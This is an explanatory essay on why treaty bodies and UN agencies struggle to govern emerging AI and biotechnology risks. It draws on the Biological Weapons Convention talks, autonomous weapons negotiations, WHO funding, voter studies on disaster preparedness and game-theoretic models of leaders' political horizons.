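# Why multilateral institutions struggle to govern emerging risks from AI and biotechnology

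## What are multilateral institutions, and what counts as an emerging risk?

A multilateral institution is a body or treaty system through which many states make and apply common rules. Some, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), have a headquarters, a large staff and a budget. Others consist of a treaty, meetings of its parties and a small office that prepares those meetings. With rare exceptions, mainly the UN Security Council, multilateral institutions cannot impose a rule on a state that has not consented to it, so much of their procedure is for obtaining consent.

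The Biological Weapons Convention shows how slowly governments can reach agreement. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. It now has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It lacks verification, meaning procedures such as declarations and inspections for checking that states keep a treaty. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the Convention stopped in 2001. In 2022 the parties created a working group to try again, and gave it sixty working days over four years.

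By the end of August 2026, the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention had used fifty-five of its meeting days. The last five run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, records that delegates were still bargaining over what a further working group might discuss about verification and whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding. Guthrie nonetheless credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators feared, although nobody can observe what states would have done without it.

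Three UN bodies matter alongside the Convention. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, passes resolutions that mostly do not bind states but can launch treaties and set up new bodies. The WHO is the UN's health agency, and its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess evidence about the technology but do not make rules.

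### From proposal to binding rule

An international rule usually passes through seven stages: mandate, negotiation, adoption, signature, ratification, entry into force and review. A single state can obstruct some stages much more than others.

A mandate is a decision to hold talks on a given subject, and its wording limits how ambitious the result can be. The Convention's working group may examine measures "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). Delegates may therefore discuss binding rules but don't have to accept any.

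Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, ran into trouble at this stage in November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, then met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They settled for two years of work by government experts, who will develop an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied in effect that a binding treaty was still possible.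 Both are right, because the parties have postponed the question of legal force to the end of the process, when any government that dislikes the experts' recommendation can reopen it.

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so one delegation can hold up a text that all the others accept. The working group on biological weapons operates this way. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States also stood alone on how to select scientific experts and on who may pay into a fund. By the group's own count, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. However, their agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and if the whole document fails, no state has to honour it.

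At the February 2026 session, some delegations argued strongly that multilateral work depends on consensus, while others complained that it gives every state a veto, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). A better, more practical argument for consensus is that a state that could have blocked a text and chose not to has less excuse for ignoring it later.

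Adoption fixes the text of a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks a different rule, while an international organisation normally adopts one by a resolution of one of its organs. Tuzmukhamedov's legal introduction to the Biological Weapons Convention, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*, records that the General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. A lone opponent could have stopped a decision by consensus, but not this vote.

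When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms, but does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after domestic approval. The time between signing and ratifying lets the government win that approval and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state can take as long as it likes to ratify, but its delay usually doesn't stop the treaty from taking effect for other states. Four states have signed the Biological Weapons Convention but never ratified it.

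A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators commonly require a set number of ratifications, and sometimes require particular states to be among them, which gives each of those states a veto. If they set no condition, the treaty is presumed to take effect only once every negotiating state has agreed to be bound. Article XIV of the Convention, as reproduced by NTI (1972), required ratification by twenty-two governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford signed the American ratification on 22 January 1975, and the treaty entered into force on 26 March.

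Even a technical agreement can take years to come into force. States adopted a convention on the judicial sale of ships on 7 December 2022, and it met its conditions for entry into force on 21 August 2025, according to a United Nations notice. The Pandemic Agreement has stalled at an earlier stage, between adoption and signature. Governments must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from them, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains. They now aim to put the annex before the WHO's assembly in May 2027, two years after adopting the main text, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

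After a treaty enters into force, its parties review it. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years to assess the treaty and take account of new science. They also hold annual meetings between these conferences. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) quotes the last review conference's decision to limit each annual meeting to three days. The disputes still holding up the working group include whether the annual meetings may make substantive decisions or only the review conference can.

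Changing the treaty itself is another matter. Once a majority of parties has accepted an amendment, it binds the states that accepted it and no others. A single objector therefore cannot kill an amendment, but it can stay outside. (Many treaties have their own rules on this. Where a treaty has none, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties.)

### Treaties and declarations

A treaty is binding because its parties intend to create legal rights and duties. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are announcing aspirations without taking on obligations, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But a declaration can still be binding. The United Nations guide lists the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty, and notes that a declaration that is not binding at first may later become binding as customary law.

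Governments use declarations because they can be agreed quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) forecasts that binding conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress will begin with non-binding agreements and statements of principle. The outcome on autonomous weapons fits that forecast so far. However, a government that relies on a declaration has no legal claim against another government that ignores it.

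Political commitments fall between the two. In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on their laboratories and biological defence programmes, but this commitment had no legal force. The parties remain split over whether every verification measure should be legally binding or whether some could be political commitments.

### Secretariats and money

A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves an institution's members. It organises meetings, circulates documents and keeps records, but the members make the decisions. The Convention had no secretariat for three decades, until a review conference in 2006 created a small Implementation Support Unit. During the August 2026 session, the unit's staff sent out revisions of the draft, sometimes overnight, and calculated how much of it delegates had agreed on. They also ran a programme, funded by five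 governments and the European Union, that brought 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva.

That last item is an example of voluntary funding, which donors give if and when they choose. Assessed contributions are compulsory shares that an institution charges its members. Negotiators often mix the two. CBW Events (2026) describes a February 2026 proposal to use voluntary contributions to set up online databases for the Convention and assessed contributions to run them.

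The choice between assessed and voluntary funding affects who has influence. A planned trust fund for scientific cooperation under the Convention was originally going to have assessed funding, but India's delegation recalled in August that the parties had switched it to voluntary funding to reach consensus. Once the fund depended on donors, any large donor could change its size, and delegates had to decide what donors would get in return. One draft offered an observer's place in the steering group to any party that paid more than a tenth of the annual target. Some delegations thought this gave funders too much influence, and others feared that funders would hold back without it. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

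### Emerging risk, dual use and short-termism

An emerging risk is a new risk, or a familiar one in new conditions, whose likelihood and consequences nobody can yet estimate well. An insurer can price car accidents from decades of records, but no such records exist for epidemics started deliberately with an engineered virus. The deliberate spread of disease is an old danger, but the conditions are changing. Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the working group, opened the August session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Khotcholava (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also counts AI-enabled risks among today's biological threats, alongside threats to agriculture and materiel, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*.

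Meyer added that the same work opens opportunities for medicine. Knowledge or equipment that serves both peaceful and harmful purposes is dual use, and the drafters of the Convention had to account for this. Article I prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden microbes, so a culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory may be unlawful elsewhere. Article X gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful use. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves which shipments are safe, importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, and the two sides have argued about this for decades.

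Short-termism means giving near-term costs and benefits more weight in a decision than the decision-maker's own stated aims justify. A government that delays a treaty because it doubts the treaty would work, or because it thinks a rival would cheat, may be mistaken, but neither reason makes it short-termist. Slowness alone is therefore poor evidence of short-termism. There must be evidence that the government said it cared about the later outcome and then discounted it anyway. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Jaakko Kuosmanen suggests electoral cycles, a human bias towards the present, lack of data and badly working institutions as possible causes, but does not try to measure them against each other.

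### Three meanings of "long-term"

People call a risk long-term for at least three reasons. The harm may arrive decades after its cause, as with sea-level rise. The harm may last, whenever it begins, as when a species dies out. Or the cost of prevention may fall now while the benefit comes after the decision-maker has left office. This third reason depends on when the official leaves office and how fast the institution works, and it can apply even when the danger is close.

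Autonomous weapons are an example from AI. The Red Cross already warns of growing risks from AI-enabled weapons, but the government experts have until about the end of 2028 to finish their work. If they recommended a binding protocol, states adopted it at once, and ratification took as long as it did for the convention on ship sales, the protocol would bind nobody before the middle of 2031. A president who began a four-year term in 2026 and accepted limits on a weapons programme would face the military and political disadvantages during that term, while a successor would benefit from any added safety.

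Biotechnology has its own example in the AI-designed viruses that Meyer described, which scientists are now reporting. In the same speech, he warned the working group that it might have to write decisions that the 2027 review conference could carry out immediately. If the group only started another process, states would have to wait until the 2032 conference to put the results into effect. Officials change posts faster than that. Before the 2022 conference, several people and organisations made an effort to teach diplomats how scientific advice to a treaty works. Guthrie estimated that by February 2026, perhaps a handful of the officials in the room had received that training.

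## How do leaders' short political horizons weaken agreements between states?

A leader's political horizon is how far ahead the leader has reason to care about results, often the time to the next election. Voters help set it. Even a leader who thinks only of the next election has a reason to prevent harm if voters reward prevention, but otherwise the leader needs some other reason. Natural disasters provide unusually good evidence on whether voters reward prevention, because researchers can measure what a government spends both before and after a flood.

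### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results in US counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They defined relief as federal spending after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness as spending beforehand on things like flood control or earthquake planning. For each election, they added up three years of spending. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and the county's past voting, to estimate whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more money than usual.

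Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief to a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. They estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect, and their best estimate of its effect was close to zero. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not collective relief, such as grants to clear debris.

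Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one.

That ratio does harm only if preparedness works, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage it prevents. A one per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Because damage was running at $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles came to $670 million, each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $7.37 within one four-year cycle. The saving rose to about $15 when they included later years, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and protective works that lose 6 per cent of their value annually.

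The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. It presumably funded the most urgent ones first, so the next project would save less. Even so, Healy and Malhotra's rough calculation for the 2000 election cycle found that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness, or $291 million in all, would have left the public about $4 billion better off. They also estimated that politicians would have spent the extra money if the political incentive for preparedness had been about an eighth as strong as the incentive for relief.

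Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" in the narrow sense that voters seem unwilling to pay for protection until a disaster has happened. Voters do not appear to remember only the last few months before an election, since relief paid earlier in the term earned about as many votes as relief paid in the final year. They were also just as indifferent to projects that began and ended within a single term, so the problem did not seem to be that one president pays for a levee and another takes the credit.

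A big enough disaster can change this for a while. California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities in late 2006. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the drop is probably smaller than it looks, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain all of it.

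### Are voters short-sighted, or unable to judge?

Election results alone do not reveal voters' reasons. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters behave just as Healy and Malhotra describe. These voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be best for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

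*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) attributes this to voters' limited information. Its model assumes that voters see the spending and whether a disaster happens, but don't know how likely the disaster was beforehand or whether the politician is corrupt. A corrupt politician would build a flood barrier even if nobody needed it, to skim money from the contract.

Suppose, for illustration, that one politician in five is corrupt and always builds a barrier, while honest politicians build one only when the risk is high, which happens a quarter of the time. Out of a hundred politicians, twenty corrupt ones and twenty honest ones would then build. A voter who sees a barrier going up should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the incumbent is corrupt from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Honest politicians can foresee this reaction, so some will not build even when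 the risk is high, which makes building look even more suspicious.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, teaching voters to care more about the future would achieve little. Voters would need a way to check that the danger was real and that the money for preventing it went where it should. Checking is harder for engineered viruses or advanced AI than for river floods, because people who live beside a river have some experience of flooding.

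Hartmann tested a related idea in southern Malawi, where floods come nearly every year. He showed villagers pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates, randomly varying what each had done about preparedness and relief and whether it had worked. Villagers gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that preparedness had been effective, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed over the six rounds also seemed to begin rewarding the effort itself. This supports the view that voters want prevention but doubt that it works. However, Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption caused this doubt, which counts somewhat against the mechanism in Gailmard and Patty's model.

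In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. They stress that this is below half and treat it as a sign of reluctance. Yet by their own figures, the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so the median respondent wanted a very large shift towards preparedness.

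Bechtel and Mannino told some randomly chosen respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and these respondents gave preparedness slightly more money, about $5 million. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference to what people wanted. More patient people favoured preparedness, but only by about two percentage points over the least patient. That gap would probably be larger if individual voters' short-sightedness were the main obstacle.

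Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and American state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators said they respond less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief.

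Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, make the boldest case that voters support prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent favoured prevention over relief, while 20 per cent favoured relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to fund disaster spending. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief. Even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government said the federal government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like covid-19 before it came.

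People can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put eleven measures on disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums in general. The difference means little, because there were only eleven measures and some of the votes were held soon after a disaster, but such a record would be odd if voters disliked prevention.

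These results can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's, because voters can favour prevention and still fail to reward it if they never hear about it. Voters could see on the ballot paper that they were deciding about flood control, and survey respondents were told what the governor had spent. In a presidential election, hardly anyone knows how much the federal government spent on local preparedness, especially when it averaged less than $2 a head in each of the five cycles, excluding a surge of firefighting grants after September 2001.

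Prevention earns incumbents few votes at the next election whether voters don't want it, don't trust it or don't notice it, but the remedy depends on the reason. If voters lack information, publicity should help. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence of this in Project Impact, a well-advertised American preparedness scheme of the late 1990s. The incumbent party's vote rose by 1.9 per cent more in the communities that took part than elsewhere, although they could not rule out other causes.

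The voters in these studies were not voting on treaties, so extending the findings from levees to international agreements is an inference. Malhotra partly makes this extension in an article for Good Authority, where he uses the 2009 findings to explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. A treaty on AI or dangerous pathogens is a kind of preparedness, and it is particularly hard for leaders to take credit for because its success is a disaster that doesn't happen, and part of the benefit goes to foreigners, who can't vote for them.

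### From voters to treaties

Suppose two states have agreed to limit a dangerous technology. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both are better off when both keep the agreement than when both cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states faced this choice only once, each would cheat.

States meet again and again, however, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Let T be what a state gets in a period when it cheats and the other does not, R what each gets when both cooperate, and P what each gets when both cheat. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a state gives to the next period's results relative to this period's. And suppose that after one act of cheating, cooperation ends for good. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth

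R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The larger this gain is relative to the difference between T and P, the more patient a state must be.

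If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If each period lasts four years and the state values next year's results at 95 per cent of this year's, its discount factor over one period is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. This is well above 0.5, so the state cooperates.

But a leader makes the decision, and this leader has a 0.6 chance of still being in office next period. If the leader values only results that arrive while in office, the leader's discount factor is 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.49. The leader therefore cheats, even though the country would do better if the leader complied.

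| Who decides | Weight on the next period | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that expects to go on indefinitely | 0.81 | 16.2 | 9.4 | Keep |
| A leader with a 0.6 chance of staying in office | 0.49 | 5.87 | 5.96 | Cheat |
| A leader who cannot stand again | 0 | 3 | 5 | Cheat |

This is short-termism in the strict sense if the government has said that it values the future at 95 per cent a year. The agreement can fail even if the other state is neither hostile nor mistaken. If that state understands the leader's position, it may decline to sign.

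The weak point is the assumption that leaders care only about results in office. Most leaders care at least a little about their reputation, their party or their country after they leave. In this example, a leader who gave later results even 2 per cent of the weight of results in office would keep the agreement, because the damage from cheating lasts so long. If the chance of staying in office were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the leader would need to give later results about 17 per cent of that weight. Short horizons can therefore wreck a pact of mutual restraint, but only if the leader is very insecure or very selfish, or the temptation to cheat is greater than in this example.

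Cooperation also depends on how quickly the other side can detect cheating and respond. The example assumes that this takes four years, during which the cheat has an advantage. If it took one year, and the risk of losing office were spread evenly over the four years, the leader's discount factor would be about 0.84 from one year to the next. That is well above 0.5, so the same insecure leader would cooperate. An agreement without verification makes cooperation less likely because the cheat keeps its advantage for longer.

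A short horizon does more damage to agreements on prevention than to agreements on restraint. A treaty might cost a country 1 during the present four-year term, perhaps for laboratories and disease surveillance, and two terms later bring a benefit of 2. To the state, that benefit is worth 2 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 1.3, which is more than the cost. To a leader with a 0.6 chance of surviving each election, it is worth about 0.48, less than half the cost. Here a small concern for posterity is not enough to make the treaty worthwhile to the leader, who would have to value results after leaving office at about 62 per cent of results in office.

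For many of the measures that governments discuss for emerging risks, officials cannot point to an immediate concession from a partner in return for the cost. This suggests that insecure leaders will find it easier to keep an existing bargain than to pay for a new precaution.

### Elections can also discipline leaders

This section has so far treated a leader's chance of staying in office as fixed, as if voters ignored what the leader did about the agreement. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, question the common belief that short political horizons must make cooperation harder. They argue that the prospect of re-election can discipline leaders, because a leader who wants another term has something to lose by letting cooperation break down.

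In the same worked example, a small electoral penalty might be enough to make the leader cooperate. Keeping the agreement is worth 5.87 to the leader and cheating is worth 5.96. If voters dislike the agreement's collapse, and cheating therefore cuts the leader's chance of winning the next election from 60 per cent to 54 per cent, cheating is worth slightly less than 5.87 and the leader cooperates. This penalty does not affect a leader who cannot stand again, so a final term can be more dangerous for an agreement than a close election.

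The discipline that Conconi and Sahuguet describe depends on voters noticing when a leader breaks an agreement. Voters can punish a breach they can see, such as a public withdrawal from a popular treaty, but they can hardly punish a secret weapons programme or a failure to fund disease surveillance that most of them have never heard of. The discipline should therefore be strongest for visible promises and much weaker for the quiet, technical work needed to prevent pandemics or AI accidents.

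### Why leaders sign weak treaties

Leaders' short horizons may weaken the treaties they sign as well as discourage cooperation. Governments have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most of which have no effective means of monitoring or enforcement. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) proposes that the wish for re-election leads incumbents to sign treaties that are both too ambitious and too weak.

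The argument depends on a difference between the political parties. Suppose the incumbent is fairly keen on protecting the environment and the challenger is not, so that complying with a treaty would do 2 units of political damage to the incumbent and 6 to the challenger. The treaty also carries a penalty for states that break it, which might be a formal sanction or a loss of standing.

With a penalty of 8, both politicians would comply, and with a penalty of 1, neither would, so in both cases the treaty would give voters no reason to prefer one to the other. But with a penalty of 4, the incumbent would comply and the challenger would break the treaty and leave the country to suffer the penalty. Voters in the middle would rather comply than be penalised, so they now have a reason to re-elect the incumbent. The incumbent therefore wants a treaty with a penalty that would hurt the country but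 that is unlikely to stop the opponent from breaking it.

The same motive explains why the commitments are too ambitious. Signing brings an electoral advantage as well as cleaner air, so the incumbent promises more than they would without an election to fight. The country is left with a large commitment that it will honour only if a party that supports it wins.

Battaglini and Harstad study environmental treaties and describe their evidence as preliminary. Their model also assumes that voters follow a treaty closely enough for it to affect their vote, which is a demanding assumption given the disaster studies. The model is most plausible where parties openly disagree about an international commitment, as American parties do over climate change. Where parties broadly agree, or few voters care, an incumbent gains nothing from designing a treaty around the opponent's likely breach. A weak treaty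 on biological weapons or AI may therefore have other causes, such as one state's refusal to accept inspections.

Still, the model is a useful reason to judge the effect of political horizons by whether the next government will carry out the promise. Counting signatures alone would suggest that re-election makes governments more cooperative.

Each state chooses when to ratify an agreement, and elections can also affect that timing. Cazals and Sauquet (2015), in *How Do Elections Affect International Cooperation?*, studied 41 environmental agreements over 1976–1999 and found a link between elections and the timing of ratification, which differed between developed and developing countries.

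That difference makes it risky to speak of a single electoral cycle in treaty-making. One government may ratify before an election because doing so is an easy way to please voters, while another may wait until afterwards because ratification looks like a new burden. A change in timing also matters less than a refusal. An election that moves ratification by some months has little effect on a treaty meant to last for decades, unless that state's ratification is the last one the treaty needs to enter into force.

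### When a long horizon gets in the way

States would not necessarily agree more readily if their leaders expected to stay in office longer. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) shows that states must settle an agreement's terms before they can keep it, and that a long horizon affects these two stages in opposite ways. States that care about the future are more likely to keep a deal once they have made it. But because the deal will last, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms.

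The earlier numbers illustrate the conflict. Suppose a state can accept terms today that will bring it 3 in every period. It believes that if it holds out for one period, the other side will give way and it will get 4 in every period after that. Without an agreement it gets only 1 while it waits, so it gives up 2 in that period to gain 1 in each later one. These later gains are worth about 4.4 to the patient state, which has a discount factor of 0.81, so it holds out. They are worth less than 1 to the insecure leader, who has a discount factor of 0.49, so the leader settles.

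Holding out is worthwhile for the patient state as long as it sees a 46 per cent chance that the other side will give way, and can otherwise still accept the original terms one period later. If both states reason like this, both will wait, and the talks may last for years although each side prefers almost any of the proposed deals to none. In Fearon's account the delegates are stubborn because they are thinking far ahead, though an outsider could easily mistake the delay for short-termism.

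A leader who ignores the future and one who values it highly may both reject the same treaty. To infer their motives, researchers need other evidence, such as whether a government objects to paying for the treaty at all or argues about how to share the gains.

Blake (2013), in *Thinking Ahead*, adds a further difficulty. He studied investment treaties, in which a government promises to treat foreign investors in certain ways and so gives up some of its freedom to change policy later. Governments that expected to remain in power for a long time sought to keep more of that freedom. They would have to live with the restrictions themselves, whereas a government on its way out would leave them to somebody else. (A departing government may even welcome this, as a way to bind its successors.)

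A short political horizon makes investment treaties more attractive to sign, because the government hopes for foreign money soon and the restrictions hurt only later, when it wants to pass a law or raise a tax that investors dislike. It has the opposite effect on a costly programme of pandemic surveillance, which the government must pay for before it sees the benefit. A short horizon could make leaders more or less willing to limit military AI, depending on whether the limits take away weapons that a government already has or only ones that it might want in ten years. A leader with an insecure hold on power might readily accept the second kind of limit, while a leader who expected to be in power when the weapons became available would bargain hard to keep the option open.

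## What in the institutions themselves makes long-term planning hard?

A treaty body's own rules on voting, funding and staffing can make it plan badly even when the leaders behind it are patient. Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, explains much of the difficulty in his book *Long Problems* (2024). He told Maertens (2024), in *Governing long problems*, that the causes and effects of a long problem span more than one generation. He thinks such problems are hard to govern because of what he calls the early action paradox, shadow interests and institutional lag.

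The early action paradox is that governments have to act before they can see the harm, when the evidence is uncertain and few people care, so opponents have the advantage. Milan's *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* quotes Hale's example of an imaginary campaigner. She has to take up an obscure cause that offers no quick win, persuade allies to put it ahead of more urgent business, get it onto a crowded agenda, and then defeat or compensate her opponents. They need to win only once, while she has to defend every victory for as long as the problem lasts. A review of Hale's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review cites oil companies, which spent vast sums to confuse the climate change debate. They knew what action would cost them, while the benefits were uncertain and far off.

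Shadow interests are the interests of people who do not exist yet. The people a problem hurts usually push hardest for a solution, but future people cannot, so someone alive has to guess what they want. In climate negotiations, for example, no one represents the dozens of generations that today's emissions will affect. Some of the carbon dioxide from coal burned early in the Industrial Revolution is still in the air.

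Institutional lag arises because rules need to be durable. Nobody would rely on an institution that changed every year, but the problem it was set up to address keeps changing. Hale's example is the 1992 UN climate convention, whose parties have never updated its original definition of industrialised countries. A country that has grown rich since then has good reason to oppose being moved into the group with heavier duties.

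Hale's account fits climate change better than it fits AI or engineered viruses. St Antony's College's *New Book by Dr Thomas Hale* lists technology governance among the long-term problems the book is concerned with, but most of the people whom an AI accident or a laboratory-made epidemic would hurt in the next ten years are already alive, and they can vote and campaign if they know about the danger. Shadow interests therefore explain less here. The early action paradox still applies fully, and institutional lag is probably worse because the technology changes within years.

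### Consensus and package deals

Under a consensus rule, a single state can block early action. Negotiators try to overcome such vetoes with package deals, in which they settle several issues together and no part is final until all parts are agreed. Suppose an inspection scheme would give one state a gain of 3 and another a loss of 1, while a fund for sharing technology would do the reverse. Each state would block the proposal that leaves it worse off, but the two proposals combined give each state a net gain of 2, so both accept the package.

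Negotiating items as a package delays agreement. Suppose delegates have ten items to settle, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of agreement by the end of the session. They would expect to adopt nine if they could adopt each item separately, but they have only a 35 per cent chance of adopting anything if they must adopt all ten or none.

Measures whose benefits come late are also at a disadvantage in packages. Suppose the package in the two-state example also included a research programme on a distant danger, which costs each state 1 now and later brings 6 to people not represented in the talks. The package would still leave each state better off by 1, so it could pass. But each state would do better still without the research, so it is the easiest item to give up when delegates need to cut something on the last night.

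A draft resolution before the World Health Assembly in May 2026 shows how late bargaining can narrow a reform. It launched a review of how the world organises its health institutions but barred the review from proposing specific mergers or changes to any organisation's mandate, even though the division of work between organisations most needed review. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, this restriction was not in the February version or the 20 April consultation. The think tank presumes that somebody lobbied for it at the last minute but does not say who.

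Delegates who decide by consensus can still agree on time when failure would have immediate consequences. The General Assembly's budget committee reached consensus on the UN's 2026 budget on 30 December 2025, two days before the money was needed. Delegates knew that if they failed, the UN would start January without a budget. They face no such immediate consequence if they fail to agree on preventing an epidemic that may come in ten years.

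### Short budgets and tied money

The WHO budgets for two years at a time and the UN for one. The WHO figures below come from Sassmannshausen's *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (2026). The UN figures come from Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025), IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

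| | WHO base budget | UN regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026–27 | 2026 |
| Amount | $4.2 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Reduction | 21% below the original plan | About 7% below 2025 |
| Staff | Nearly a quarter fewer by mid-2026 | Almost 19% fewer posts |
| Unpaid dues | Over $184 million for 2025 | $1.46 billion in autumn 2026 |

The WHO cut its planned budget after the United States, its largest contributor, withdrew. In May 2026 it was still $420 million short of the reduced budget. It was also short $553 million for emergency operations, which it funds through separate appeals.

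Even in better years, WHO managers have planned without knowing how much they could spend. In May 2025, about seven months before the 2026–27 budget began, the organisation had secured 60 per cent of its funding. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reports that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called this an improvement, because the previous budget had been 50 per cent funded at the same stage and the one before it 43 per cent. A five-year disease surveillance programme would need money from at least three of these two-year budgets.

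Donors also earmark much of the money, which means they tie it to a particular purpose. WHO's staff manual describes most of the organisation's funds as contributions for a detailed project on terms agreed with the donor. The Center for Global Development calculates that these now make up 91 per cent of voluntary contributions. Suppose a donor pays for a three-year project on one disease. WHO hires specialists for it, but cannot reassign them if a different disease appears in the second year. When the project ends, WHO has to find another donor or let the specialists go, and donors are hard to find between outbreaks.

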